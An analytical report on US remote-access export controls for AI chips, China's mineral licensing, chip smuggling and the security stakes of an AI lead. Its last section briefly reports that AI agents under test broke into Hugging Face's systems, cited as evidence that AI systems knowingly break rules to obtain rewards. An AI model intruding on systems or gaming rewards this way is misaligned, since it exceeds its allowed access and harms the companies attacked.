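The US government approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia's licensed sales of the H200 and related products to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments but did not explain why. Beijing had also been holding back imports. The US government never allowed Nvidia to sell its newer Blackwell chips to China, according to The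 Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips abroad.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) aims to close that gap. BIS released it in mid-November as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) notes that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect on 19 November, the day the Federal Register published it. The public has until mid-January 2027 to comment. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), a legal note of 3 December, mentions no amendment.

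The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule instead of BIS, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about issuing it. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says he had never seen this happen before. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, thinks the controversy around Nvidia and Megaspeed drove the rule. The controversy may have affected the timing, but The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reports that officials were already drafting a remote-access rule in late August, before Huang's resignation.

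A Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could still get that level of computing power by renting the chips abroad, having someone divert them through a third country, or designing its own and ordering them from a foreign foundry. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) matches each route to a part of the new rule.

For rentals, an exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP (the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved) to certain companies. These are companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. BIS decides on applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial that still applies to most direct sales to China.

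The threshold applies to the combined computing power of a rental split between "linked data centres", which are sites that share resources and workloads as a single system. Suppose a provider rents 500 H100s in Johor and another 500 in Bangkok to the same Chinese company. Each site is below the threshold of 12 million TPP, but if the provider runs them as one system, the total is about 15.8 million, which exceeds it.

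An exporter such as Nvidia or a server maker must also obtain evidence that the data centre checks who its tenants are and whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before it ships. The rule also covers tenants from unrestricted countries that train models for a Chinese company, such as a Singaporean firm that rents 2,000 chips on the company's behalf.

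The restriction stays with the chips after the sale. If a data centre later takes on enough Chinese business to exceed the threshold, it needs a licence itself, even if it had no part in the original export. Exporters have to warn buyers of this in writing. Putting the chips into servers made outside the United States doesn't remove the restriction. BIS normally exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but it has ruled out that exemption here.

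Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The deadline is 17 February 2027, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. A Chinese video company could rent thousands of chips abroad to choose which clip a user sees next, provided the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The exception excludes systems that generate new content, such as captions or videos. BIS considers recommenders less of a threat, but the exception may be hard to enforce because the same chips could train a language model at night, when fewer people are watching. Its scope is also unclear. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points to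 a passage in the rule's preamble suggesting that data centres serving recommenders would need a licence after 90 days.

To reduce diversion through third countries, BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. For chips made to order, the rule gives foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome the January 2025 presumption. The number left depends on where the designer or its parent company is based.

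The rule also formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations, including its controls on model parameters. The government had never enforced it.

### How much computing 12 million TPP provides

VOA put the threshold at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, while National Law Review calculated 758 H100s. Both figures are right because they refer to different generations of hardware. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them total 12,000,656. A newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 333 of them fall just below the threshold and 334 exceed it.

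| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

For a frontier developer, this is very little. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used 10²⁶ operations as the size at which developers had to report a training run. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they reach 40% of their peak speed. Then 758 H100s perform

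758 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

and need about 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or more than ten years, to reach 10²⁶. Using 8-bit arithmetic for most of the work could cut that to a little over five years. To finish in 100 days with 16-bit arithmetic, a developer would need about 29,000 H100s, nearly 39 times the threshold.

But 758 H100s are enough to build a useful model. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, in the training data. A model with 40 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore requires 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which the 758 chips could complete in about three months.

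BIS could have set a much higher threshold if it only wanted to stop frontier training runs. The AI Diffusion Rule's annual allowance for one customer was more than twice the new threshold, which WilmerHale calls "notably low". BIS may have chosen a low number because it wants to restrict running models as well as training them, since it cites both in the rule. Developers also need chips for experiments and for adapting existing models, and a threshold of 29,000 chips would miss nearly all of that work.

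A low threshold also makes it harder to split a large project. If the limit were 15,000 H100s, a developer could rent just under that number from each of two providers and try to join the two clusters later. With a limit of 757, the developer would need dozens of providers, and linking their sites for a single training run would exceed the threshold. Using separate sites is less of a problem for running a finished model, because each site can hold its own copy and serve different users.

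A third purpose may be to collect information. A company that applies for a licence has to tell BIS who wants the chips, and BIS can then approve the rentals it considers harmless. In that case the threshold is closer to a reporting requirement than a ban. How restrictive it is will depend on how many licences BIS grants and how quickly. BIS had already approved much larger direct sales to several Chinese internet companies, which each received about 10,000 H200s in 2026, around 13 times the threshold.

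### What the rule means for third countries

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips in the early 2020s, after it became harder to sell the chips to China. Some of the growth in imports came from data centres built to serve Chinese customers. Companies in these four countries now bear much of the burden of the American rule, although their governments had no say in it.

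In the five countries where chip imports need a licence, American companies are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, while a Malaysian-owned data centre has to apply for a licence even if it has no Chinese customers. Both face the same limit on renting to Chinese companies.

| Transaction | Position under the rules since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia sells B200s to a company in Shanghai | Licence needed, and BIS presumes refusal |
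| Nvidia sells B200s to a Malaysian-owned data centre with no Chinese customers | Licence needed, decided case by case |
| Nvidia sells B200s to an American-owned data centre in Malaysia with no Chinese customers | No licence, but monthly reports |
| Nvidia sells B200s to a German data centre that will rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company | Licence needed, decided case by case |
| Nvidia sells 5,000 B200s to a German data centre that will rent 300 of them to Chinese companies | No licence |
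| A Chinese company rents 1,000 B200s in Virginia | Outside the rule, because nobody has exported the chips |

The Virginia case follows from BIS's authority, which covers exports. National Law Review points out that the rule refers throughout to foreign data centres. The result looks odd if the aim is to keep computing power from Chinese developers, since they get the same power wherever the chips are.

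BIS will consider how well each of the five countries enforces its own controls and cooperates with American officials. It is also watching for governments that tolerate evasion, which it warns could face import restrictions or a lower status in the American export system. Singapore can therefore improve its companies' chances by helping with investigations such as the one into Megaspeed. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for organisations the US has already approved.

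The controls affect other countries less. A European data centre can still buy American chips for its ordinary customers without a licence, though it will have to provide more information about who they are. Israeli chip designers, however, cannot qualify for one of the two approved categories that let foundries ship their chips without a licence.

### Doubts about legal authority

BIS used to hold that renting out computing power was not an export. In 2009 it advised that the regulations do not cover a provider who sends the customer no goods, software or technology, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale questions whether the 2018 act authorizes every part of the new rule.

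BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. Its sponsor, Michael Lawler, told Congress that the existing "physical export controls" do not apply to remote access. A company challenging the rule in court could cite his statement and BIS's support as evidence that Congress had not yet granted the power.

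The government's case for the rule is stronger when Nvidia ships a chip than when a data centre changes tenants. Shipping a chip is clearly an export, and BIS has long refused licences because of what a buyer might do with the goods. When a data centre that has owned its chips for years changes tenants, BIS treats the change as a "transfer (in-country)", although the chips stay in the same building and under the same owner.

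BIS also claims that an older rule already covered many rentals. The October 2023 controls applied to exports "for an entity" in China, and BIS now interprets this to include any Chinese company that uses more than 50% of a data centre's computing power. It has invited companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves. A provider that relied on the 2009 advice and rented 60% of its chips to a Chinese company in 2024 could therefore have broken the law without knowing it. Morrison Foerster calls such claims "contestable". They might discourage companies from applying for licences, since an application would reveal their past rentals.

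### Arguments for and against the controls

BIS argues that advanced models could help China and other rivals develop weapons of mass destruction, attack critical infrastructure and change the military balance. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists all three among the reasons for the November rule. This argument applies even if Chinese companies are honest about their plans, because the army could later use a general-purpose model that a company trained for commercial reasons.

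Many members of Congress think the controls are still too weak. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule as closing loopholes that China had exploited for years. Rented computing power was becoming a large loophole. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that overseas rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7%, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. If that forecast was roughly right, controls on shipments alone would have missed much of the computing power they were meant to restrict.

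The main argument against the controls is that they create customers for Chinese chip makers. Huang argued this for years while lobbying for sales to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, made a related argument in January 2026. Defending the H200 policy, he said that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". He also said that export controls should change with technology, and by then the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip.

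Both sides are predicting what a Chinese developer will do if it can't get Nvidia chips. If it has to work with less compute, the controls increase the American lead, but if it buys from Huawei instead, they give Huawei revenue and experience. Developers are more likely to end up with less compute when they are denied the newest chips, which Chinese makers find hardest to match, and more likely to switch to Huawei when they are denied older ones. That favours the policy of selling some older chips while withholding the latest, but officials have to keep judging how good the Chinese alternatives are.

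Rentals keep Chinese developers on American hardware without handing it over, and the provider can cut off access if relations worsen. Someone who accepts Huang's reasoning could therefore prefer rentals to sales. But a customer that loses access keeps any model it has already trained. The case for allowing rentals is therefore stronger for running models, which needs chips continuously, than for training them. The threshold doesn't distinguish between the two uses, but BIS could do so when it reviews licences.

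The cost to American companies is also disputed. Jefferies, an investment bank, forecast that the November rule might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), The Vanguard USA's summary of other outlets' reporting. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, replied that the rule would not affect total revenue because so many other customers were waiting for chips. She had an interest in reassuring investors, but her reasoning fits a market where Nvidia can sell everything it makes. By that reasoning, the rule would cost Nvidia little during the shortage and more once supply caught up with demand.

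Frequent rule changes also create risk for investors who comply. A data centre can take years to plan and build, and since January 2025 the US government has issued a worldwide licensing system, abandoned it, left rentals of computing power largely unrestricted, and then restricted them with 90 days' notice. A Malaysian investor who followed US rules throughout could still end up with a data centre that cannot lawfully serve its intended customers.

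Trump has not settled the disagreement within his administration. On the day the rule came out, he described "two different views", one favouring a friendlier approach to China and the other more willing to risk a confrontation, and said both were acceptable. Lutnick has wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards (Wang, 2026, *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*), so the rule could fit either view and lead to many approvals or very few.

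## How China has responded and what the controls have achieved

Chinese companies have smuggled restricted chips, rented them abroad, and found ways to train models with less computing power. The Chinese government has supported a domestic chip industry, kept out many of the American chips that Washington allows to be sold to China, and restricted exports of minerals that American manufacturers need. These responses have made the US controls less effective, but China still has far less computing power than the United States.

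### Export licences for minerals

China's mineral controls work much like the American chip controls. An exporter of a listed material needs a licence from the Ministry of Commerce, which can grant, refuse or delay it. China has a strong position because it supplied 99% of the world's gallium in 2024, according to US government figures in Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*. Chip makers use gallium in power electronics and radio components. China also produces about 69% of the world's rare earths and has 85% of the processing capacity, according to Ekonomim's *Çin'den nadir toprak elementlerinin ihracatına ilişkin yeni karar*. These 17 metals are used in magnets, electric motors and weapons guidance. They aren't especially scarce, but refining them takes specialised technology.

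China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium in August 2023. In December 2024 it banned exports of both to the United States, along with antimony and superhard materials such as industrial diamonds. Many observers saw the ban as retaliation for the Biden administration's latest chip restrictions, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, China extended the licensing requirement to seven rare earths and the magnets made from them.

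The rules of 9 October 2025 went much further, because they applied to factories outside China. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1% of its value, or if its maker had used Chinese extraction or processing technology. For example, a South Korean company would have needed a licence to sell an American customer a $5,000 motor containing $10 worth of Chinese rare earths, which is 0.2% of the motor's value. The US foreign direct product rule applies to chips from Taiwan in a similar way.

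Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, later that month. China suspended its newest rules for a year and, in November 2026, extended the suspensions by two months, but the older controls still apply.

| Chinese control | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for gallium, germanium and antimony | In force |
| Ban on selling these to the United States, and stricter reviews of graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
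| Ban on sales to US military users | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | In force |
| October 2025 rules, including the 0.1% rule | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

American civilian buyers can therefore obtain all of these minerals, but only with Beijing's permission. The ministry can raise or lower the supply without changing the rules. Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* reports that rare earth exports rose 75% between September and October 2025, after three months of decline and before the suspension began. Western governments have paid for new refineries, but in late 2025 Tom's Hardware expected none to reach a useful scale within a year.

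### Keeping permitted chips out

When Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China, his AI adviser, David Sacks, hoped the sales would take customers from Huawei. Within days he had doubts, saying in an interview, "They're rejecting our chips" (Eastland, 2025, *China rejecting Nvidia's H200 chips, pushing for self-reliance*, Bloomberg). He thought Beijing had understood the American plan and wanted to support Huawei.

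Beijing rationed Nvidia's H200 chips rather than banning them. Officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many they wanted and for what purpose, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Officials also considered allowing imports only for companies that bought Chinese chips as well. By July 2026, they had told companies they could buy limited numbers for training but should favour Chinese processors for running models. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report, cites an estimate that the total might be below 200,000. This policy gives Chinese developers American chips for training, where they are hardest to replace, and leaves Huawei a large market.

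US officials have emphasised how few chips China took. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Bessent blamed "a paucity of orders" for Nvidia's decision to stop shipping them (Asianet Newsable's *Scott Bessent Says Trump-Xi Talks Did Not Address Jensen Huang*).

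Chinese companies evidently wanted American chips even though they ordered few H200s, and their own government was the main obstacle to buying them. Nvidia and AMD had asked BIS for permission to sell more than 3.4 million H200s and comparable chips to companies with Chinese ties. BIS had approved about a quarter of that number by May, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, an Associated Press report. In mainland China, the price of a server with eight H200s roughly tripled in a year, to about $900,000. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that needs no special approval from Washington.

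Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. That figure is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China that Nvidia reported for the quarter to late October. If those sales covered all 600,000 chips, each would have sold for only $4,000, a small fraction of an H200's price. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stockpile as sold or the sources' number is too high.

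### Making chips and memory at home

Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told a House committee that China wants domestic suppliers at every stage, from chips to finished applications. Huawei is its most important supplier of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028.

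High-bandwidth memory is Huawei's tightest bottleneck. US controls limit what Huawei can import, and Chinese makers are still learning to produce the memory in volume. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. By 2028, Nvidia will also get about nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, hence the forecast that Huawei will produce only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory that year, the figure would rise to only about 11%.

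Huawei's chips improve slowly because its manufacturers are limited to older production processes. The company plans to stack circuits vertically to fit more into the same area, but the first AI chip built that way isn't due until 2030. Some of Huawei's earlier progress depended on foreign parts. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wrote in December 2025 that Huawei had used shell companies to illegally obtain parts from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers. He expected its next chip to be worse, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*.

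*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), tests more generous assumptions. In its scenario, Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, and 4 million in 2027. CFR calculates that Huawei's output would still fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia's output would grow faster.

China has had more success buying the machines that make chips. Chinese companies bought $38 billion worth in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, according to a House investigation described in Quartz's *China gets around U.S. chip export rules, lawmakers warn*. The sales were legal. American, Japanese and Dutch rules differed, so a non-American supplier could often sell to a Chinese factory when American companies could not.

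Software is another weakness. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* explains that developers have written most AI code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and that the Chinese alternatives have more bugs and poorer documentation. These problems matter less for running a finished model than for training a new one. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to train some. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats the claim as unverified.

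Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Smugglers usually hide the final buyer. In October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business. Prosecutors allege that servers worth more than $300 million went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork about who would use them. In such cases, investigators reconstruct the route from shipping and payment records months or years later, according to *5G CATS* (2026), a technical paper on chip trafficking.

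Researchers can only estimate how much computing power has been smuggled into China. Epoch AI puts the total at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Trade statistics support part of this estimate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, but smuggling would also produce a gap like this one. At $30,000 a chip, the gap would account for roughly 100,000 chips, so most smuggled chips must have taken other routes if the median estimate is right.

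Much less is known about rentals, because cloud companies do not publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese companies. A blog post from May 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the amount available to Chinese companies between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. If China has about 2 million of its own, as Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies, rentals could add a third to that or more than quadruple it. The upper figure is the most Chinese companies could have rented, and the actual amount is probably well below it.

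Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule on remote access "sets everyone back in China", which gives some indication of how much rentals matter (The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*). The same article reports that researchers found numerical patterns in the published parameters of leading Chinese open-weight models, suggesting that developers had trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. The patterns alone can't show whether developers smuggled or rented any such chips.

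According to Epoch AI, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* measures ownership instead of location, and estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and that their share was falling. Neither figure includes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

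### Training with less computing power

Developers who can't get more chips can look for training methods that need fewer. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, put the general improvement in efficiency at about 400% a year. At that rate, a result that needs 100 chips today would need about 20 a year from now.

Efficiency therefore turns a shortage of chips into a delay. Suppose a Chinese developer has one seventh of its American rival's computing power, roughly the ratio between the two countries' totals. It can match the rival's current model once the required computing power has fallen by a factor of seven. If requirements fall fivefold each year, this takes

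ln 7 / ln 5 ≈ 1.2 years

or a little over 14 months. The American developer can use the better methods too, and will have built something stronger by then. More efficient training helps the follower keep up but doesn't make the rival's extra chips useless.

Some methods mainly help developers that are behind. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one, which saves some of the work of discovering how to produce those outputs. Published research has a similar effect.

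### How far behind Chinese models are

Measured gaps are much shorter than 14 months. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, the UK AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks.

The gap in scores between the top American and Chinese models fell from 17.5–31.6 percentage points in early 2023 to 2.7 points by March 2026, according to Stanford AI Index figures on the unofficial website *US vs China*. The 2.7-point figure comes from a ranking in which users choose between two models' answers. Such rankings can miss large differences on difficult tasks that few users attempt.

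None of these measures isolates the effect of export controls. Epoch AI compared open models with closed ones, but China and the United States each have both kinds. The British institute tested only two models on one type of task. Even a perfect comparison of all American and Chinese models would not show how far behind China would have been without the controls.

| China's position without the controls (hypothetical) | Measured gap | Effect of the controls |
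|---|---|---|
| Four months behind | Four months | None |
| Level | Four months | Four months |
| Two months ahead | Four months | Six months |

China might have been behind even without the controls because its AI companies have less money. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. American private investment in AI in 2025 was 23 times China's, although this excludes Chinese state spending.

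The controls may also have had more effect than the gap suggests. Chinese developers trained many of their models on American chips that they had bought before a ban, rented or smuggled, so these models show what China could do under leaky controls. And model quality doesn't measure how many people a developer can serve. If two companies have equally good models, the one with more chips can run many more copies, which lets it serve more customers and conduct more experiments.

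### Do the controls preserve the lead or help Chinese chip makers?

Supporters of the controls argue that large chip sales to China would erase much of the American advantage. CFR estimates that 3 million H200s would have given China more AI computing power than it could make for itself before 2028 or 2029. Nvidia, by contrast, said in late 2025 that three years of "overbroad" controls had strengthened foreign competitors and cost American taxpayers billions.

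The two arguments lead to different predictions.

| | If controls preserve the lead | If controls speed Chinese self-sufficiency | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's | Stays very low | Catches up | Under 4%, with a further fall forecast |
| Chinese demand for American chips | Stays high, because substitutes are poor | Falls as substitutes improve | High among companies, but Beijing limits purchases |
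| Use of Chinese chips | Grows mainly where American ones are unavailable | Grows even when American ones are on offer | Growing, with government pressure to use them |
| Gap between the best models | Stays wide or grows | Narrows | A few months, and narrower than in 2023 on one measure |

The evidence on chip production favours supporters of the controls. Huawei is not gaining on Nvidia, and the price of imported H200s is not falling. Both should be happening if the controls were quickly making China self-sufficient. The controls are also the best explanation for Huawei's difficulties, since its main shortage is of foreign memory that the United States has restricted.

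The evidence on models partly supports critics of the controls. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite a large disadvantage in chips. If the controls were meant to keep advanced AI out of China, they have failed, but they have probably had some success in limiting how much of it China can build and run. It is hard to say how much because the amount of rented computing power is unknown.

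Beijing's response to the H200 is harder to interpret. China continued to support Huawei even when it could buy better American chips, which suggests that looser controls would not have stopped its drive for self-sufficiency. Nvidia could reply that Beijing had already learned from the earlier controls not to depend on American suppliers, so Washington's offer of the H200 came too late to change its mind.

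China's chip makers could still succeed in the long term. Geopolitechs argues that once customers, software developers and data centres have adapted to Chinese chips, Nvidia might find few buyers even if Washington lifted its controls. The case for the controls is therefore strongest for the next few years, and the case against them depends more on the 2030s. An official who expects AI to transform military power before 2030 will give the near-term advantage more weight than one who expects decades of competition.

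### How both countries lose

The chip contest isn't strictly zero-sum, because both countries lose from it. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26% in 2021 to 13% in 2024 and under 8% in the first nine months of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025). Nvidia's Chinese revenue still rose from about $7 billion in 2021 to $17 billion in 2024, because the whole AI market was growing. The company's loss from the controls is the additional revenue it would have earned without them, which nobody can observe.

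Chinese companies pay more for scarce chips or use worse ones. In late 2025, Beijing was considering up to $70 billion of incentives for factories that would partly duplicate foreign ones. Western governments are likewise duplicating China's mineral refineries. Such projects make each side less vulnerable, but they use money and skilled workers to produce things the other can already make more cheaply.

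Both countries also remain exposed to sudden shortages. A conflict that stopped chip production in Taiwan would hurt American and Chinese manufacturers. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States.

A government that cares about relative gains may still accept these losses. Suppose the United States loses 1 from the controls and China loses 3. In Grieco's formula, the value to Washington is −1 − k(−3 + 1), or −1 + 2k, where k is its concern for the gap. Washington therefore prefers the controls to free trade if k is above 0.5.

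Suppose China retaliates with mineral restrictions that cost the United States another 2 and China another 1. The United States now loses 3 in total and China loses 4. The controls are then worth −3 + k to Washington, which should keep them only if k is above 3. Restricting its own exports makes China poorer, but the threat may be worth the cost if it persuades Washington to back down.

### Bargains over chips and minerals

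Threats of this kind led to the Busan truce. After China announced its October 2025 rules, Trump threatened a 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software. Under the truce, Washington delayed the Affiliates Rule, which would have extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies half owned by listed firms, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls And What It Means* (2025). It also suspended the threatened tariff. Beijing suspended the October rules and its ban on selling several minerals to the United States, and agreed to issue general licences for them, according to Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026).

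Neither government gave up its most important controls. Trump said that Nvidia's Blackwell chips would remain off limits (Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures, easing key flashpoint* (2025)), and Beijing still required licences for rare-earth exports. The two sides mostly traded away new restrictions, some only a few weeks old. This makes the truce less impressive as cooperation, but it spared both countries the damage of carrying out their threats.

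The bargain has survived at least one serious dispute. The Vanguard USA reported that China's Ministry of Commerce promised unspecified countermeasures after the United States restricted remote access to chips in November 2026. Instead, eight days after BIS released the rule, the ministry extended the suspension of its mineral ban. It may have been saving its retaliation for later or trying to protect the trade talks.

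The short extension suited Beijing, which wanted to keep its options open. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the new date roughly matched the end of the tariff truce on 10 January 2027. Frequent deadlines let each side respond quickly if the other breaks its word, but a manufacturer can't plan a factory around permission that lasts two months. The day after China's announcement, Washington unveiled plans for new tariffs on its major trading partners, including 20% on Chinese goods.

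## Why the security stakes of frontier AI make each side fear the other's gains

The trade truce did not lift the US ban on selling Nvidia's best chips to China. US officials defend such controls largely because they expect a lead in AI to become military power. In Grieco's formula, that expectation raises k, the weight a government gives to the gap between its own gains and its rival's. The size of k should depend on what the leading country could do with its models.

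### How a lead in AI could become power

Hacking is the route with the most direct evidence. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to obtain a reward. The incident also shows that agents can get into a real company's systems, though a military network may be much harder to enter.

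A country with the best hacking model could find flaws in its rival's software before the rival fixed them. That advantage might be brief, since two Chinese models were only months behind the frontier on cyber tasks in the UK AI Security Institute's tests described above. But an intruder who gets in during those months may stay hidden even after the defender's tools have caught up. Rendall and colleagues warn that a government could enter a crisis without knowing that its systems were already compromised.

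The evidence on intelligence and weapons consists mostly of forecasts. Some analysts fear that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, could locate a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design an impenetrable missile defence. A country with both capabilities could attack without fearing nuclear retaliation. James Fearon, whose work on bargaining appears above, replies that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if superintelligent AI had devised them. Neither claim can be tested, because no such system exists.

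*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the speed of invention matters more than the particular weapon, because a country with superhuman AI scientists could develop and field one new weapon after another before its rivals had countered the first. Sceptics point out that even brilliant designs have to go through procurement and production, which take time.

AI may also help commanders plan faster, which would leave both sides less time to think in a crisis. Governments can't count AI the way they count missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments could look at the same models and each conclude that it would win a war. Rendall and colleagues add that fear of a disarming attack could make a state quick to attack, even if the fear was unfounded.

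### Whether AI research can speed itself up

The largest claimed advantage would come from AI that improves AI. Hendrycks and Khoja use the term "intelligence recursion" for research that AI systems carry out entirely by themselves, which they distinguish from today's practice of people using AI to help. If recursion worked, a lead of a few months could grow into one that no rival could close.

Whether the process would sustain itself depends on two rates. Suppose the next generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation then doubles the speed of research. If each new generation is also 1.5 times as hard to develop as the one before, the waiting time shrinks by a quarter each time, to 9 months, then 6.75, and so on. Added together, even an endless series of generations would take only

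12 / (1 − 0.75) = 48 months

If each generation is instead 2.5 times as hard, the waits grow to 15 months, then almost 19, and progress slows even though the researchers keep getting faster.

Bottlenecks also limit how much AI can speed up research. If AI could do 70% of the work instantly but the other 30% still took as long as before, research would go at most 3.3 times as fast. That 30% might be waiting for new chips or for experiments to finish. A country with more chips would then keep an advantage even if both countries had equally good AI researchers, which is one reason the two governments compete for compute.

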